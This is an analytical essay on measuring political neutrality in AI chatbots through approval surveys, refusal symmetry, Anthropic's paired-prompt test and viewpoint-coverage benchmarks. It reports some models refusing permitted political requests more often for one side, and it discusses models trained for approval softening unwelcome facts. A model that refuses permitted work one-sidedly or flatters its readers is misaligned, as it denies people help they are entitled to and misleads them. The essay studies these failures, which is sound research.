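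### What 7,434 people made of the answers

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 US issues on which people disagree about values, including gun control, school vouchers and abortion. For each issue they took ten questions, almost all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly worded on either side. They collected eight responses to each question, 1,600 in total. Five were default responses, one each from Grok 4.1, Llama Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with a target length of about 150 words. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced response, which had an opening, two paragraphs of equal length, one for each side, and a closing that took no side.

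The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans online, with deliberate shares of conservatives, moderates and liberals. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one response on each, without knowing which model wrote it. These were the average approval scores:

| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Share of issues on which it was the best equal-approval answer |
|---|---|---|---|
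| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Conservative argument (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Liberal argument (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

Every issue had at least one response that scored above 0.60 with both sides. People who disagree about abortion can therefore partly agree on what makes a good answer about it. GPT's default response had a 12-point gap in favour of the liberal side, and its balanced response had a one-point gap. The same model wrote both, so the instructions account for most of the difference.

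The balanced response gave each side a paragraph of equal length, so the results also show that equal coverage predicts equal approval fairly well. On 8 of the 20 issues, though, a default response from Claude, Gemini or GPT did better than the balanced one. The best response on each issue is only the best of the eight tested, and a better-written answer might have beaten them all. The figures for single issues are also rough, because each type of response got about 186 approval ratings per issue, divided between the two sides. A difference of two or three points on one issue could easily be chance.

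Grok's default responses had almost no overall lean, but they rarely reached the frontier, because other responses pleased both sides more. The average gap was small because leans on different issues cancelled out. Liberals liked Grok's answers more than conservatives did on issues such as abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives liked them more on others, including deportation and taxes on the wealthy. A person who asks only about abortion gets no benefit from an opposite lean on deportation. The other four models' defaults leaned liberal on average, though most of the defaults leaned conservative on a few issues, including school vouchers.

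People approved less of a balanced response than of one that argued for their own side. The average drop was about 6 points for each side, well under the 10% that Stray and colleagues give as an upper limit. But it was 26 points for conservatives on abortion and 14 for liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people disliking any inclusion of the other side. That is plausible, but the balanced response also gave the reader's own side only one short paragraph, and some people may have wanted the fuller argument. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by testing that short paragraph by itself.

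Hall's findings seem to conflict with this. In his data, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers without slant than to answers slanted towards either party. The results may differ because Hall classified answers by readers' own judgments of slant, and a reader who agrees with an answer may not notice that it is one-sided. Stray and colleagues told the model to write one-sided arguments, so they knew which answers were slanted whether or not readers noticed.

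The wording of the survey also matters. When Stray and colleagues asked about "This AI response is fair" instead of "I approve of this AI response", agreement was lower by 2% or less on average for a balanced response than for one favouring the person's own side. People apparently found an argument for their own side about as fair as an answer that covered both. Stray's original question, whether an answer fairly includes a person's view among others, was meant to separate fair treatment from agreement. But answers to the different survey questions rose and fell together, so the separation is at best partial.

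### Trust as the reason for balance

Stray and colleagues define neutrality by approval because they think its purpose is to keep the trust of both sides. They would prefer one source that everyone trusts to several that each serve an opposing camp. They ask only that some widely used models be neutral, not all models. They also accept that a neutral model may change people's minds, since a model that never did would have to hide the facts most likely to change them.

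The survey gives this defence some support. People who approved of a response were also more likely to say that they could trust the AI and would use it again. But they gave all these ratings on one page, after reading one response, so the survey could not show whether someone would still trust a chatbot after a year of answers that never fully take their side.

Stray and colleagues also draw on research into conflict mediation, but one of the works they cite complicates their case. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, studies a mediator who advises one side to make a concession because its opponent is ready to fight. The advice works only if that side believes it. Harvard Gazette's *Which side are you on?* (2002) quotes his explanation that a mediator who has no stake in the dispute and wants only to avoid war has a strong incentive to give this warning even when it is false. Crescenzi,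 Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, summarise his result as showing that bias makes a mediator more credible.

Kydd later found limits to this. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006) models how mediators build trust between two parties. It concludes that mediators fail if they are biased towards one side or want only cooperation. They succeed if they care about the issue and hold a moderate position, and wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for a limited amount of bias or indifference.

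A model trained only to win approval from both sides would score better if it softened any fact that upset people, and users who knew this would have a reason to doubt its answers. Stray and colleagues reply that the two sides check each other. Both read the same answer, so a misleading argument for an abortion ban should lower the answer's approval among supporters of legal abortion. Stray and colleagues expect this to push models towards accuracy, but they leave the question to future research.

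The check fails when both sides share a mistake. Suppose that most people on both sides of the abortion debate overestimate how many abortions take place late in pregnancy. An answer that repeats the error scores 0.70 with each side, and one that corrects it scores 0.60 with each. Neither answer has a gap between the sides, but the accurate one is off the frontier because both sides approve of it less, so only the false one meets the definition. A company could avoid this by removing inaccurate answers before choosing among the rest, but it would then need a separate standard of accuracy, and approval alone would no longer define a good answer. Hall made a similar point about perceived slant when he told Harrison that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct.

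Someone also has to define the sides. For abortion, Stray and colleagues used "legal in all or most cases" and "illegal in all or most cases". This puts a person who wants a total ban in the same group as one who would allow exceptions for rape, although they might want very different answers. The researchers suggest finding the positions from opinion data instead. One method chooses k positions to represent n people and guarantees representation to any group of at least n/k people with similar enough views. With 1,000 people and four positions, a group needs 250 members for this guarantee. A group of 200 is guaranteed representation only if there are at least five positions, so whoever chooses k can decide whether the guarantee covers that group.

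The method represents people rather than arguments, so it can leave out a thoughtful position with few supporters and include a poor one with many. Stray thinks surveys can handle perhaps three to five groups per question. He also warns that someone could flood the training data with one view to make it seem more common than it is. These problems make the definition harder to apply fairly, but a company could at least publish the list of sides it used and let people object to it.

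Some people object to any response that presents more than one view. In the survey, one participant rejected a balanced response on school vouchers, writing "There are not two sides of this coin". Participants strongly disliked only 4% of balanced responses, compared with 14% of one-sided ones. Yet the large loss among conservatives on abortion suggests that resistance is greatest on some of the most divisive issues, where a shared source would be most valuable. If those readers move to a chatbot that agrees with them, the balanced one will have lost their trust.

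The definition also sets no minimum level of approval. Stray imagines that only 20% of each side might approve of the best possible answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. That answer would count as neutral, but it could hardly serve as a source that everyone trusts. Stray gives another reason for giving it anyway: people who hold opposing views deserve equal respect. This reason does not depend on how readers react, but it is a moral claim, and a company that relies on it has to defend it as one.

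## Refusal symmetry: treating mirrored requests alike

Refusal symmetry is easier to measure than balance, because a tester mainly has to count refusals. The tester sends a model many mirrored requests, such as the two abortion essays, and records which ones it declines. If the model declines a share p₁ of the requests that favour one side and a share p₂ of those that favour the other, the refusal gap is p₁ − p₂, which is zero for a symmetric model.

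### Two ways to close a gap

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 1,000 pairs of requests about abortion, each pair asking for one essay in favour of a ban and one in favour of legality. The chatbot refuses 80 of the requests for a pro-ban essay (8%) and 20 of the requests for a pro-legality essay (2%), a gap of six percentage points. Its developer can close the gap by making it refuse 60 more pro-legality requests, which brings both rates to 8%, or by making it fulfil 60 more pro-ban requests, which brings both to 2%. The first change results in 160 refusals in total and the second in 40.

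Any equal refusal rate satisfies refusal symmetry, including 0% and 100%, so a company needs another rule to set the level. *PowerBench* (2026), which tested 24 models on requests that would shift power, found average refusal rates from 1.3% to 35.2%. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of the test report for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that model refused 13.5% of political requests, compared with 4.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and its refusals were spread evenly across ideological perspectives. Mythos Preview therefore satisfies refusal symmetry, although it refused political requests at more than three times the rate of Opus 4.6.

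Meta chose to make its models refuse less often. It said that Llama 4 declined under 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, according to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025). Meta also said that unequal refusals had fallen below 1%, according to interest.co.nz. Meta was trying to correct a political lean, and 404 Media's *Facebook pushes its Llama 4 AI model to the right* quotes its statement that leading models "historically have leaned left" on such topics. Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Axios that refusals are important for making a model usable by many people, and that he did not know why Meta would advertise having fewer. Dodge objects to how rarely the model refuses, so Meta could not answer him by showing that its refusals are equal.

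A low refusal rate also makes a small gap easier to achieve. If a model refuses 2% of all requests, and half of the requests come from each side, the gap cannot exceed 4 points, because the most uneven split is 4% against 0%. A company that cut the rates in the abortion example from 8% and 2% to 0.8% and 0.2% would shrink the gap from 6 points to 0.6. Opponents of abortion would still be refused four times as often as supporters, but far fewer people would be refused at all.

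A model can also refuse as many conservative requests as liberal ones while treating mirrored requests differently. This might happen if it declines every essay for banning abortion and every essay for banning handguns but writes the opposing essays. Counting the pairs in which the model declines exactly one request would reveal the difference. If it refuses 8% of requests on one side and 2% on the other, that share is 6% when every refusal on the smaller side is in a pair where the model declined both requests, and 10% when none is. If it refuses 5% on each side, the share can be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

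### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

A model that refuses mirrored requests equally often may still favour one side in the essays it does write, so developers and researchers have extended symmetry to the depth, quality and hedging of its responses. This extended standard is close to Patten's neutrality of treatment.

The best-documented test of this kind is Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* (Shen, Appel and colleagues, 2025), which the company published with its data and grading instructions. OpenAI's evaluation, by contrast, scores answers to realistic ChatGPT prompts for several kinds of bias. Anthropic's works as follows:

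1. The researchers started from 60 broad subjects in US politics, such as police reform and abortion, and divided them into 150 topics.
2. They wrote opposing requests on each topic for a range of tasks, including formal writing, analysis and humour. One template begins "tell me a funny story arguing that". With nine task types and 150 topics, this makes 1,350 pairs.
3. The model under test answers both requests in each pair.
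4. A second model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the two answers and chooses between three verdicts: the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. It looks for evidence and persuasiveness in arguments, originality and execution in creative writing, and completeness, clarity and accuracy in explanations.
5. The grader also scores each answer separately for refusal and for opposing perspectives, meaning how far it admits counterarguments, caveats or doubt.

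For each pair, the grader assigns a probability to each verdict, and the pair passes if "similarly helpful" gets more than about 0.5. The even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs that pass, so a pair at 0.51 counts the same as one at 0.99.

The score doesn't show which side a model favours. On 1,350 pairs, a model that scores 95% has about 68 failures. In one such model, 34 might favour the left and 34 the right, while in another all 68 might favour the left. Only the second model has a consistent lean, though both score 95%. The grader's choice between "first is better" and "second is better" shows which side each failure favours, so Anthropic could publish this information without running new tests.

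If the model writes one abortion essay and declines the other, the grader should prefer the essay and fail the pair, but if the model declines both, the grader can call the answers similarly helpful and pass it. Anthropic therefore reports the refusal rate separately, but that figure averages over both sides of each pair, so it doesn't show whether the model refuses one side more often. The grader also ignores warnings and apologies when deciding whether an answer is a refusal, so an essay that opens with a paragraph of regret still counts as compliance.

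The third score is the hardest to interpret. The grader rates hedging from 1, a direct and confident argument, to 5, an answer so hedged that its position is unclear. Ratings of 4 and 5 count as including opposing perspectives, and Anthropic treats a higher share of them as better. That may be right for someone who wants to understand the abortion debate, but a user who asked for the strongest case for a ban might reasonably consider an essay rated 5 a failure. An average also doesn't show whether a model treats both sides alike, because the model could hedge every essay for a ban and none for legality.

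### The scores since November 2025

Anthropic first published results in November 2025, for models that newer ones have since replaced. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest even-handedness score, 97%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%. Accounts differ on the two Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* gives 95% for both, whereas Anthropic's announcement gives 95% for Opus 4.1 and 94% for Sonnet 4.5, and Fortune (2025) agrees on Sonnet. For four of the models, the announcement gave figures on all three measures:

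| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% | 3% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The models rank differently in each column. Llama 4 came last on even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views slightly more often than Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them most often and also refused more requests than Sonnet 4.5 or Grok 4. Based on this table, a buyer who wants a model that argues any side on request would choose Grok 4, while one who wants readers to see counterarguments would choose Opus 4.1.

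Meta also reported almost no unequal refusals for Llama 4. Meta and Anthropic used different questions, so their refusal rates need not match. Even so, a model can agree to nearly every request on both sides and still write much better for one of them.

Later Claude models show the same divergence between scores. Mythos Preview scored lower than Opus 4.6 on even-handedness (94.5% against 97.4%) but included opposing perspectives more often (47.0% against 43.9%). In April 2026, Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% on even-handedness. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was then substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing views. In June, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on even-handedness, but offered opposing perspectives at nearly double the rate of Sonnet 4.6 and had the lowest refusal rate of the three,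 at 4.7%.

Anthropic's October post gave Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handedness scores of 99%, as reported in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot. According to the article, the Anthropic pages checked did not give the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for this result. If the company used all 1,350 pairs, 99% means about 14 failures, compared with 68 at 95%. That is a real improvement by the test's own measure, but scores this close to 100% make it hard to tell good models apart.

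Comparisons over time are also imprecise, because Anthropic changed how it handles some answer formats for the June tests, which slightly altered the results of older models. In those tests, all three models did better when they could reason at length before answering. Anthropic ran the tests with its public system prompt, so developers who leave that prompt out may get less even-handed answers. Anthropic advises them to add similar instructions.

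The Stochastic Parrot also ran 36 mirrored pairs of its own. Two graders from outside Anthropic judged Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. A test this small cannot confirm a score of 99%, since even a perfect 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%. In repeated trials of one pair, which requested an email involving a neighbour, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined the Republican version seven times out of ten and the Democratic version once out of ten. If the true refusal rates were equal, a difference at least that large would occur only about 2% of the time. The result covers only one request, so it is weak evidence about the model in general. But testers should repeat each pair, because a single attempt could easily have produced two emails or two refusals and missed the difference.

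### Whether the graders agree

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, graded both Anthropic's models and their rivals, so the company checked whether other graders would reach the same verdicts. It used each model's answers to 250 requests. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders doing a similar task agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

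These percentages look better than they are, because most pairs are even-handed and two graders who almost always judge them so will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.76 between the two Claude models and 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. If the 92% and the 0.55 describe the same comparison, chance alone would produce about 82% agreement, and the graders closed just over half of the gap between that and perfect agreement. Agreement on whole models was stronger, with a correlation of 0.86 between the even-handedness scores from Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

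The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic read the disputed answers by hand, according to an appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, for instance saying only that the issue is complex and people disagree. It also passed pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly better argued. Claude marked both kinds as failures. Llama 4's low score thus depends partly on a strict reading of "similarly helpful". The strict reading seems right for the abortion essays, since a user who asks for an essay and gets a remark about complexity has in effect been refused.

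Agreement between models does not show that they are right. People may agree less often because supporters and opponents of legal abortion honestly differ over which of two essays is more persuasive. A model grader gives a single verdict even when the public would be divided, and graders trained on similar text may share a slant that comparing them would not reveal. Anthropic could test for this by asking people on both sides of an issue to grade the same pairs, much as Stray and colleagues did with single answers.

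Even a program that only detects refusals can be biased. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) asked 18 models about the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump on 45 topics. The researchers noticed that their refusal detector labelled answers about Trump as refusals more often than answers about Biden. They replaced the names with "A" and "B" before counting, and still found a pattern in Biden's favour in every model. Hiding names would not work for an essay on abortion, because almost every sentence shows which side the essay is on.

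Testers also disagree about what a refusal is. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares two ways of scoring answers that decline to take a position. One treats them as missing, and the other scores them as 5, the midpoint of the paper's scale. Suppose a model gives four answers at 2 and declines to take a position six times. Its average is 2 under the first method and 3.8 under the second. The second method is better suited to an answer that lays out both sides of the abortion debate than to one that says nothing.

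### What makes two requests mirror images

All these measurements assume that the requests in a pair differ only in the side they favour, but for abortion it is not obvious which requests those are. The opposite of "argue that abortion should be illegal" might be "argue that abortion should be legal", "argue that the present law should stay" or "argue that abortion should be legal until birth". If a model is reluctant to defend positions that few people hold, pairing a total ban with the first of these might produce a gap, and pairing it with the last might remove it. A tester has to decide how extreme each position is, and the answer can depend on whether they use public support, distance from current law or the number of cases each rule would affect.

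Mirrored requests can have the same wording even when there is more evidence for one side than the other. One of Anthropic's templates reads "what research backs up the position that", followed by a claim. If twenty good studies support one claim and two support its opposite, an honest model will write a fuller answer to the first. A grader who counts statistics and expert testimony will then find the pair uneven. The model could raise its score by padding the weaker answer or leaving studies out of the stronger one, but either would make it a worse guide to the research.

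Researchers can match mirrored requests more closely when the subject is international conflict. For *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios about war crimes, genocide and other violations of international law, each with an aggressor and a target. They then swapped only the two countries' names, keeping details such as the year and the invented place names the same. They asked seven models to classify the act legally, rate its severity and defend each side in turn. A grader scored the difference between the two answers from 0 to 15.

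Responses to mirrored requests differ somewhat even when politics cannot be the cause, so the researchers included as controls invented countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria, and real pairs without recent conflicts, such as France and Germany. Every model treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than these controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. Without the controls, a tester would have overstated the bias of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in particular, which scored 4.53 on the political pairs but 3.75 on the controls.

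Refusals distorted the scores, raising some and lowering others. In 22.3% of the political pairs, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries, for example by calling the events factually wrong. Excluding pairs with rejected premises lowered its score from 4.96 to 3.27. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions.

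Even these pairs are not perfect mirror images. A scenario in which China invades Taiwan and one in which Taiwan invades China can use the same words, but the second is much less plausible, and a response that points this out reflects facts about the world. Abboud and colleagues set the scenarios in the future so that models could not reject them as false history. They also told the models to accept the premise, which made the answers from three of the seven models more even. They acknowledge that their method cannot fully separate political bias from judgments of plausibility.

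The two requests in a mirrored pair can also differ in legality. Two requests to criticize a leader may differ only in the leader's name, but in some countries such criticism is a crime. A company might argue that this difference is relevant. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that widely used models from five companies were significantly less likely to criticize political regimes that restrict free expression. The Board, which reviews decisions about speech on Meta's platforms, sees a risk that models spread the effect of these laws to users in other countries.

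Tests can also keep the request fixed and change the user. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models short biographies of the user and found that the refusal rates of two Llama models varied by 8 to 17 percentage points with the user's ideology or race, but only by 2 to 6 points with gender, age or education. A model could pass every paired-prompt test run without user information and still refuse conservatives more often than liberals, or the reverse. Refusal symmetry should therefore cover users as well as requests, at least where the model knows something about the user.

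### When one request is false or more harmful

One user might ask a model to "Write an article showing that abortion causes breast cancer", and another to "Write an article showing that abortion does not cause breast cancer". Large studies have found no link between abortion and breast cancer. A model that writes both articles with equal skill treats the requests symmetrically but misleads readers of the first article. If it declines the first request or corrects the claim, the pair counts against it in a test of symmetry.

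A fairer counterpart to the first request would be a false claim that helps the other side, such as "Write an article showing that no baby born before 28 weeks survives". A model that declines both is applying one rule, that it will not present falsehoods as fact. But such a rule can still produce unequal totals. Let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of false requests on the two sides, and suppose that the model declines a share q of false requests and a share t of the others, whichever side they favour. Then:

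refusal gap = (f₁ − f₂) × (q − t)

In the earlier example, suppose that 8% of the requests for a ban and 2% of those for legality asked for false claims, and that the model declined exactly those (q = 1 and t = 0). The gap is then 6 points, although the model's decisions did not depend on which side a request was on. To close the gap, the company would have to make the model decline 60 honest essays for legality or write 60 dishonest ones for a ban, and neither change would make the model more neutral. The sensible test is to compare the two sides' refusal rates on requests for false claims, and separately on all other requests. Both gaps are zero in this example.

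A company could abuse this defence by labelling any claim it dislikes as false. People who believe in the cancer link will also see the refusal as bias, and Axios notes that models focused on accuracy can appear biased when the facts favour one side. A company can limit the problem by publishing which claims it treats as false and on what evidence, so that critics can check whether it allows equally weak claims that favour the other side. It still has to judge the evidence, and refusal symmetry is no guide to doing so.

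Judging harm raises the same difficulty, except where the harmful task is identical. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) tested whether models would write election disinformation in the voice of different personas. Most models seldom refused, but the three that often did were much more likely to refuse for a right-wing persona than for a left-wing one. The deception was the same, so the difference is hard to defend. A clear remedy is to refuse both requests, because nobody has a good claim to help with disinformation.

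Other pairs are less clear. Suppose one user wants a list of the doctors who perform abortions in a city, and another wants a list of the people who organize protests outside its clinics. Both lists could lead to harassment. Opponents of abortion have murdered several American doctors, so a company might judge the first list more dangerous and decline only that one. Protest organizers could answer that they receive threats too, and that the company has underestimated the danger to them. If the company applies the same threshold of danger to everyone, its unequal refusals resemble the law in *McCullen*, which mainly burdened one side without singling out its views. But outsiders can check whether the company does this only if they know how it estimated each danger.

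Anthropic makes an exception of this kind in its test, since it expects an unbiased model to engage with all political requests that are not harmful. It uses a separate set of pairs to check how well its models distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones. For the April tests, it matched 300 harmful election requests, such as attempts to generate misinformation, with 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. These results address Dodge's concern about the level of refusals better than any symmetry score could, but they depend on Anthropic's own division between harmful and legitimate requests. A campaign that disagrees with that division would need to see the 600 requests to argue against it.

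## Exposure diversity: the range of views a person meets

Exposure diversity concerns how many different views and sources reach a person, while balance and refusal symmetry compare sides, usually two. An answer on abortion could give 100 words to a total ban and 100 to legality without limits, and it would pass most tests of balance. But it would leave out a ban with exceptions for rape, a limit at twelve weeks, a limit at viability, a separate decision by each state, and legality without public funding. An answer can also be diverse but unbalanced, for example if it names all seven positions but gives three quarters of its length to one.

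### What is on offer and what people take in

The term "exposure diversity" comes from media policy. *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems* (Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto, 2018) uses it for the content that an audience actually selects, as opposed to everything available to it. Someone in a city with ten newspapers who reads only one has a diverse supply but narrow exposure. More supply doesn't necessarily broaden exposure. *Diversity by Design* (Helberger, 2011) argued that the abundance of online media makes it harder for people to choose diversely.

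Recommender systems, which pick the posts or articles each user sees, made the gap between the views available and the views people meet more pressing. *Recommenders with a Mission* (Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues, 2021) says developers usually judge these systems by clicks and short-term engagement, and proposes measures drawn from democratic theory instead. But trying to change what people consume is more intrusive than widening what they can choose from. In 2012 the British media regulator Ofcom described an ideal in which most people use a range of news sources. A House of Lords report responded in 2013 that policy could consider what people consume, but that any intervention should be limited to what is supplied.

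Chatbots blur the line between the views supplied and the views a person meets. A search engine shows a list of links, and the user decides which to open. A chatbot chooses among the pages and writes one answer, so the user may never learn of a view it left out. A rule about what the answer contains is formally a rule about supply, but it also determines much of what the user meets.

Helberger and colleagues found no agreed definition of diversity, and they trace this to the different purposes people have for it. They describe three:

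- Diversity can serve individual choice. The designer then makes people aware of their options and measures whether they are satisfied.
- It can serve public debate, by bringing people into contact with opposing arguments so that they form more considered opinions and tolerate one another better.
- It can challenge whatever view dominates, by giving extra prominence to marginal voices. The designer must then give up neutrality and balance.

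If asked about abortion, a chatbot built for individual choice might list the main positions and offer to explain any of them. One built for debate would give the best arguments for each widely held position, whether or not the user wanted them. One built to challenge might spend most of its answer on a view that neither major party holds. A company that promises "diversity" without naming a purpose could mean any of these, and the third is incompatible with viewpoint neutrality.

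### Views within one answer

The Overton window is the range of positions that the public treats as acceptable. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues used it in 2024 to define Overton pluralism, in which an answer presents every reasonable response to a question. They count a response as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.

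They contrast this with distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers vary between conversations in the same proportions as public opinion. If 70% of people favour legal abortion, the model argues for it in 70% of conversations and against it in the rest. Someone who asks once meets one view, and someone who asks three times has only a 63% chance of meeting both (1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³). Overton pluralism is therefore closer to what exposure diversity requires. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* concludes that when developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, much of the variety moves from separate answers into one longer answer.

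Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the definition into a score. Let W(x) be the set of reasonable viewpoints on question x. For a model M:

coverage(M, x) = (number of viewpoints in W(x) that M's answer represents) / (number of viewpoints in W(x))

The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all questions, so it runs from 0 to 1. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the share of people who hold it.

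To find the viewpoints, the researchers recruited 1,208 people, chosen to match the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. They used 60 questions, of which 15 were political and 45 concerned values in everyday life, such as whether piracy is theft. Each participant was given three questions. For each question, they wrote their own view, voted on other participants' statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represented their perspective. A program then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model counted as representing a viewpoint if the group rated its answer at least 4 on average.

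The program found six viewpoints on gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini represented two of them, including the largest, which favoured stricter laws and included about 61% of participants. Its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage was 0.66. The other seven models represented none.

These are the scores after adjustment for differences between questions:

| Model | All 60 questions | All 60, weighted | 15 political questions |
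|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

In the first column, only Gemma's score differs from the average by more than chance would explain. DeepSeek V3 came first overall and last on politics, so a model's score on everyday values is weak evidence of how it handles abortion. An imaginary model that represented only the largest group on every question would get a weighted score of 0.52, higher than every real model except DeepSeek V3.

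Companies have since replaced all eight models. The researchers scored three later models on the political questions by having Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how people would rate their answers. Grok 4 got 0.35, GPT-5.1 got 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.19, the lowest of all. These predictions are less certain than the human ratings, and the same method had overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by about 0.10.

The scores also depend heavily on how the program divided people into groups. On a question about conversion therapy for gay people, Claude 3.7 Sonnet represented only 2 of 13 viewpoints, but 82% of participants held one of those two. About 60 people answered each question, so the other eleven viewpoints must have had about one person each, yet the unweighted score counted each of them as much as the largest group. On a question about whether Russia is an ally, the same model represented 4 of 8 viewpoints,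 but only 7% of participants held one of those four. The weighted score corrects for group size, but a model then loses little by ignoring small minorities. A company faces the same choice between equal and proportional treatment when it decides how to divide an answer's words between two sides.

If a group's ratings are averaged, its viewpoint can also count as missing when most of its holders felt mostly represented. For example, if 60% of the group rate an answer 4 and the rest rate it 3, the average is 3.6, which is too low for the viewpoint to count as present.

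Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with the readers' slant ratings collected by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. Among the seven models in both datasets, readers tended to rate those with higher OvertonScores as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland centrist answer can appear neutral while leaving out most views. The gun control result is consistent with that explanation, but a correlation of this size among only seven models could easily be chance.

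Developers can directly train models to cover a range of views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), a small model scored 41.3 on average in one test after such training, compared with 23.2 when the researchers only instructed it to give several perspectives. But users can reduce coverage unintentionally. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with claims that people had made in online discussions, and found that the models covered fewer of those claims once the user had revealed a belief. Someone who opens with "As a Catholic, I wonder whether abortion should be legal" may therefore get a narrower range of views than someone who asks the same question without mentioning their religion.

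Another kind of test measures the range of views a model can be made to argue. *POW* (2025) had 27 models write short essays in the voice of various political personas, and measured how much of a two-dimensional political map the essays covered. A model that will argue any position on abortion has a wide range by this test, but a user who asks for only one essay meets only one of those positions.

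### The sources behind an answer

An answer can present several views that all come from one publisher, or cite many publishers that all express the same view. Users who want to check a claim depend on the cited sources, so it matters who publishes them.

Before the 2026 midterms, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, audited chatbots' use of partisan sites that look like local newspapers. It published the audit through Politico on 25 September. NewsGuard asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, and collected 168 answers. Of these, 48.2% cited at least one such site, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 13 answers (7.7%), the only source credited in the text was a partisan site.

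| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

The percentages fit 24 answers per chatbot, so ChatGPT cited such sites in 17 answers and Grok in 7. That gap is probably real, but Claude and Gemini differ by only two answers, which could be chance. NewsGuard chose questions involving the sites it was studying, so the audit doesn't measure how often chatbots cite them when answering ordinary election questions. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

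Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often in the period, so the chatbots may have reflected an imbalance in the available material. The two figures add up to exactly 48.2%, which means no answer cited sites from both sides. The way NewsGuard wrote its questions may explain this, but a reader of any one answer still saw partisan reporting from at most one side.

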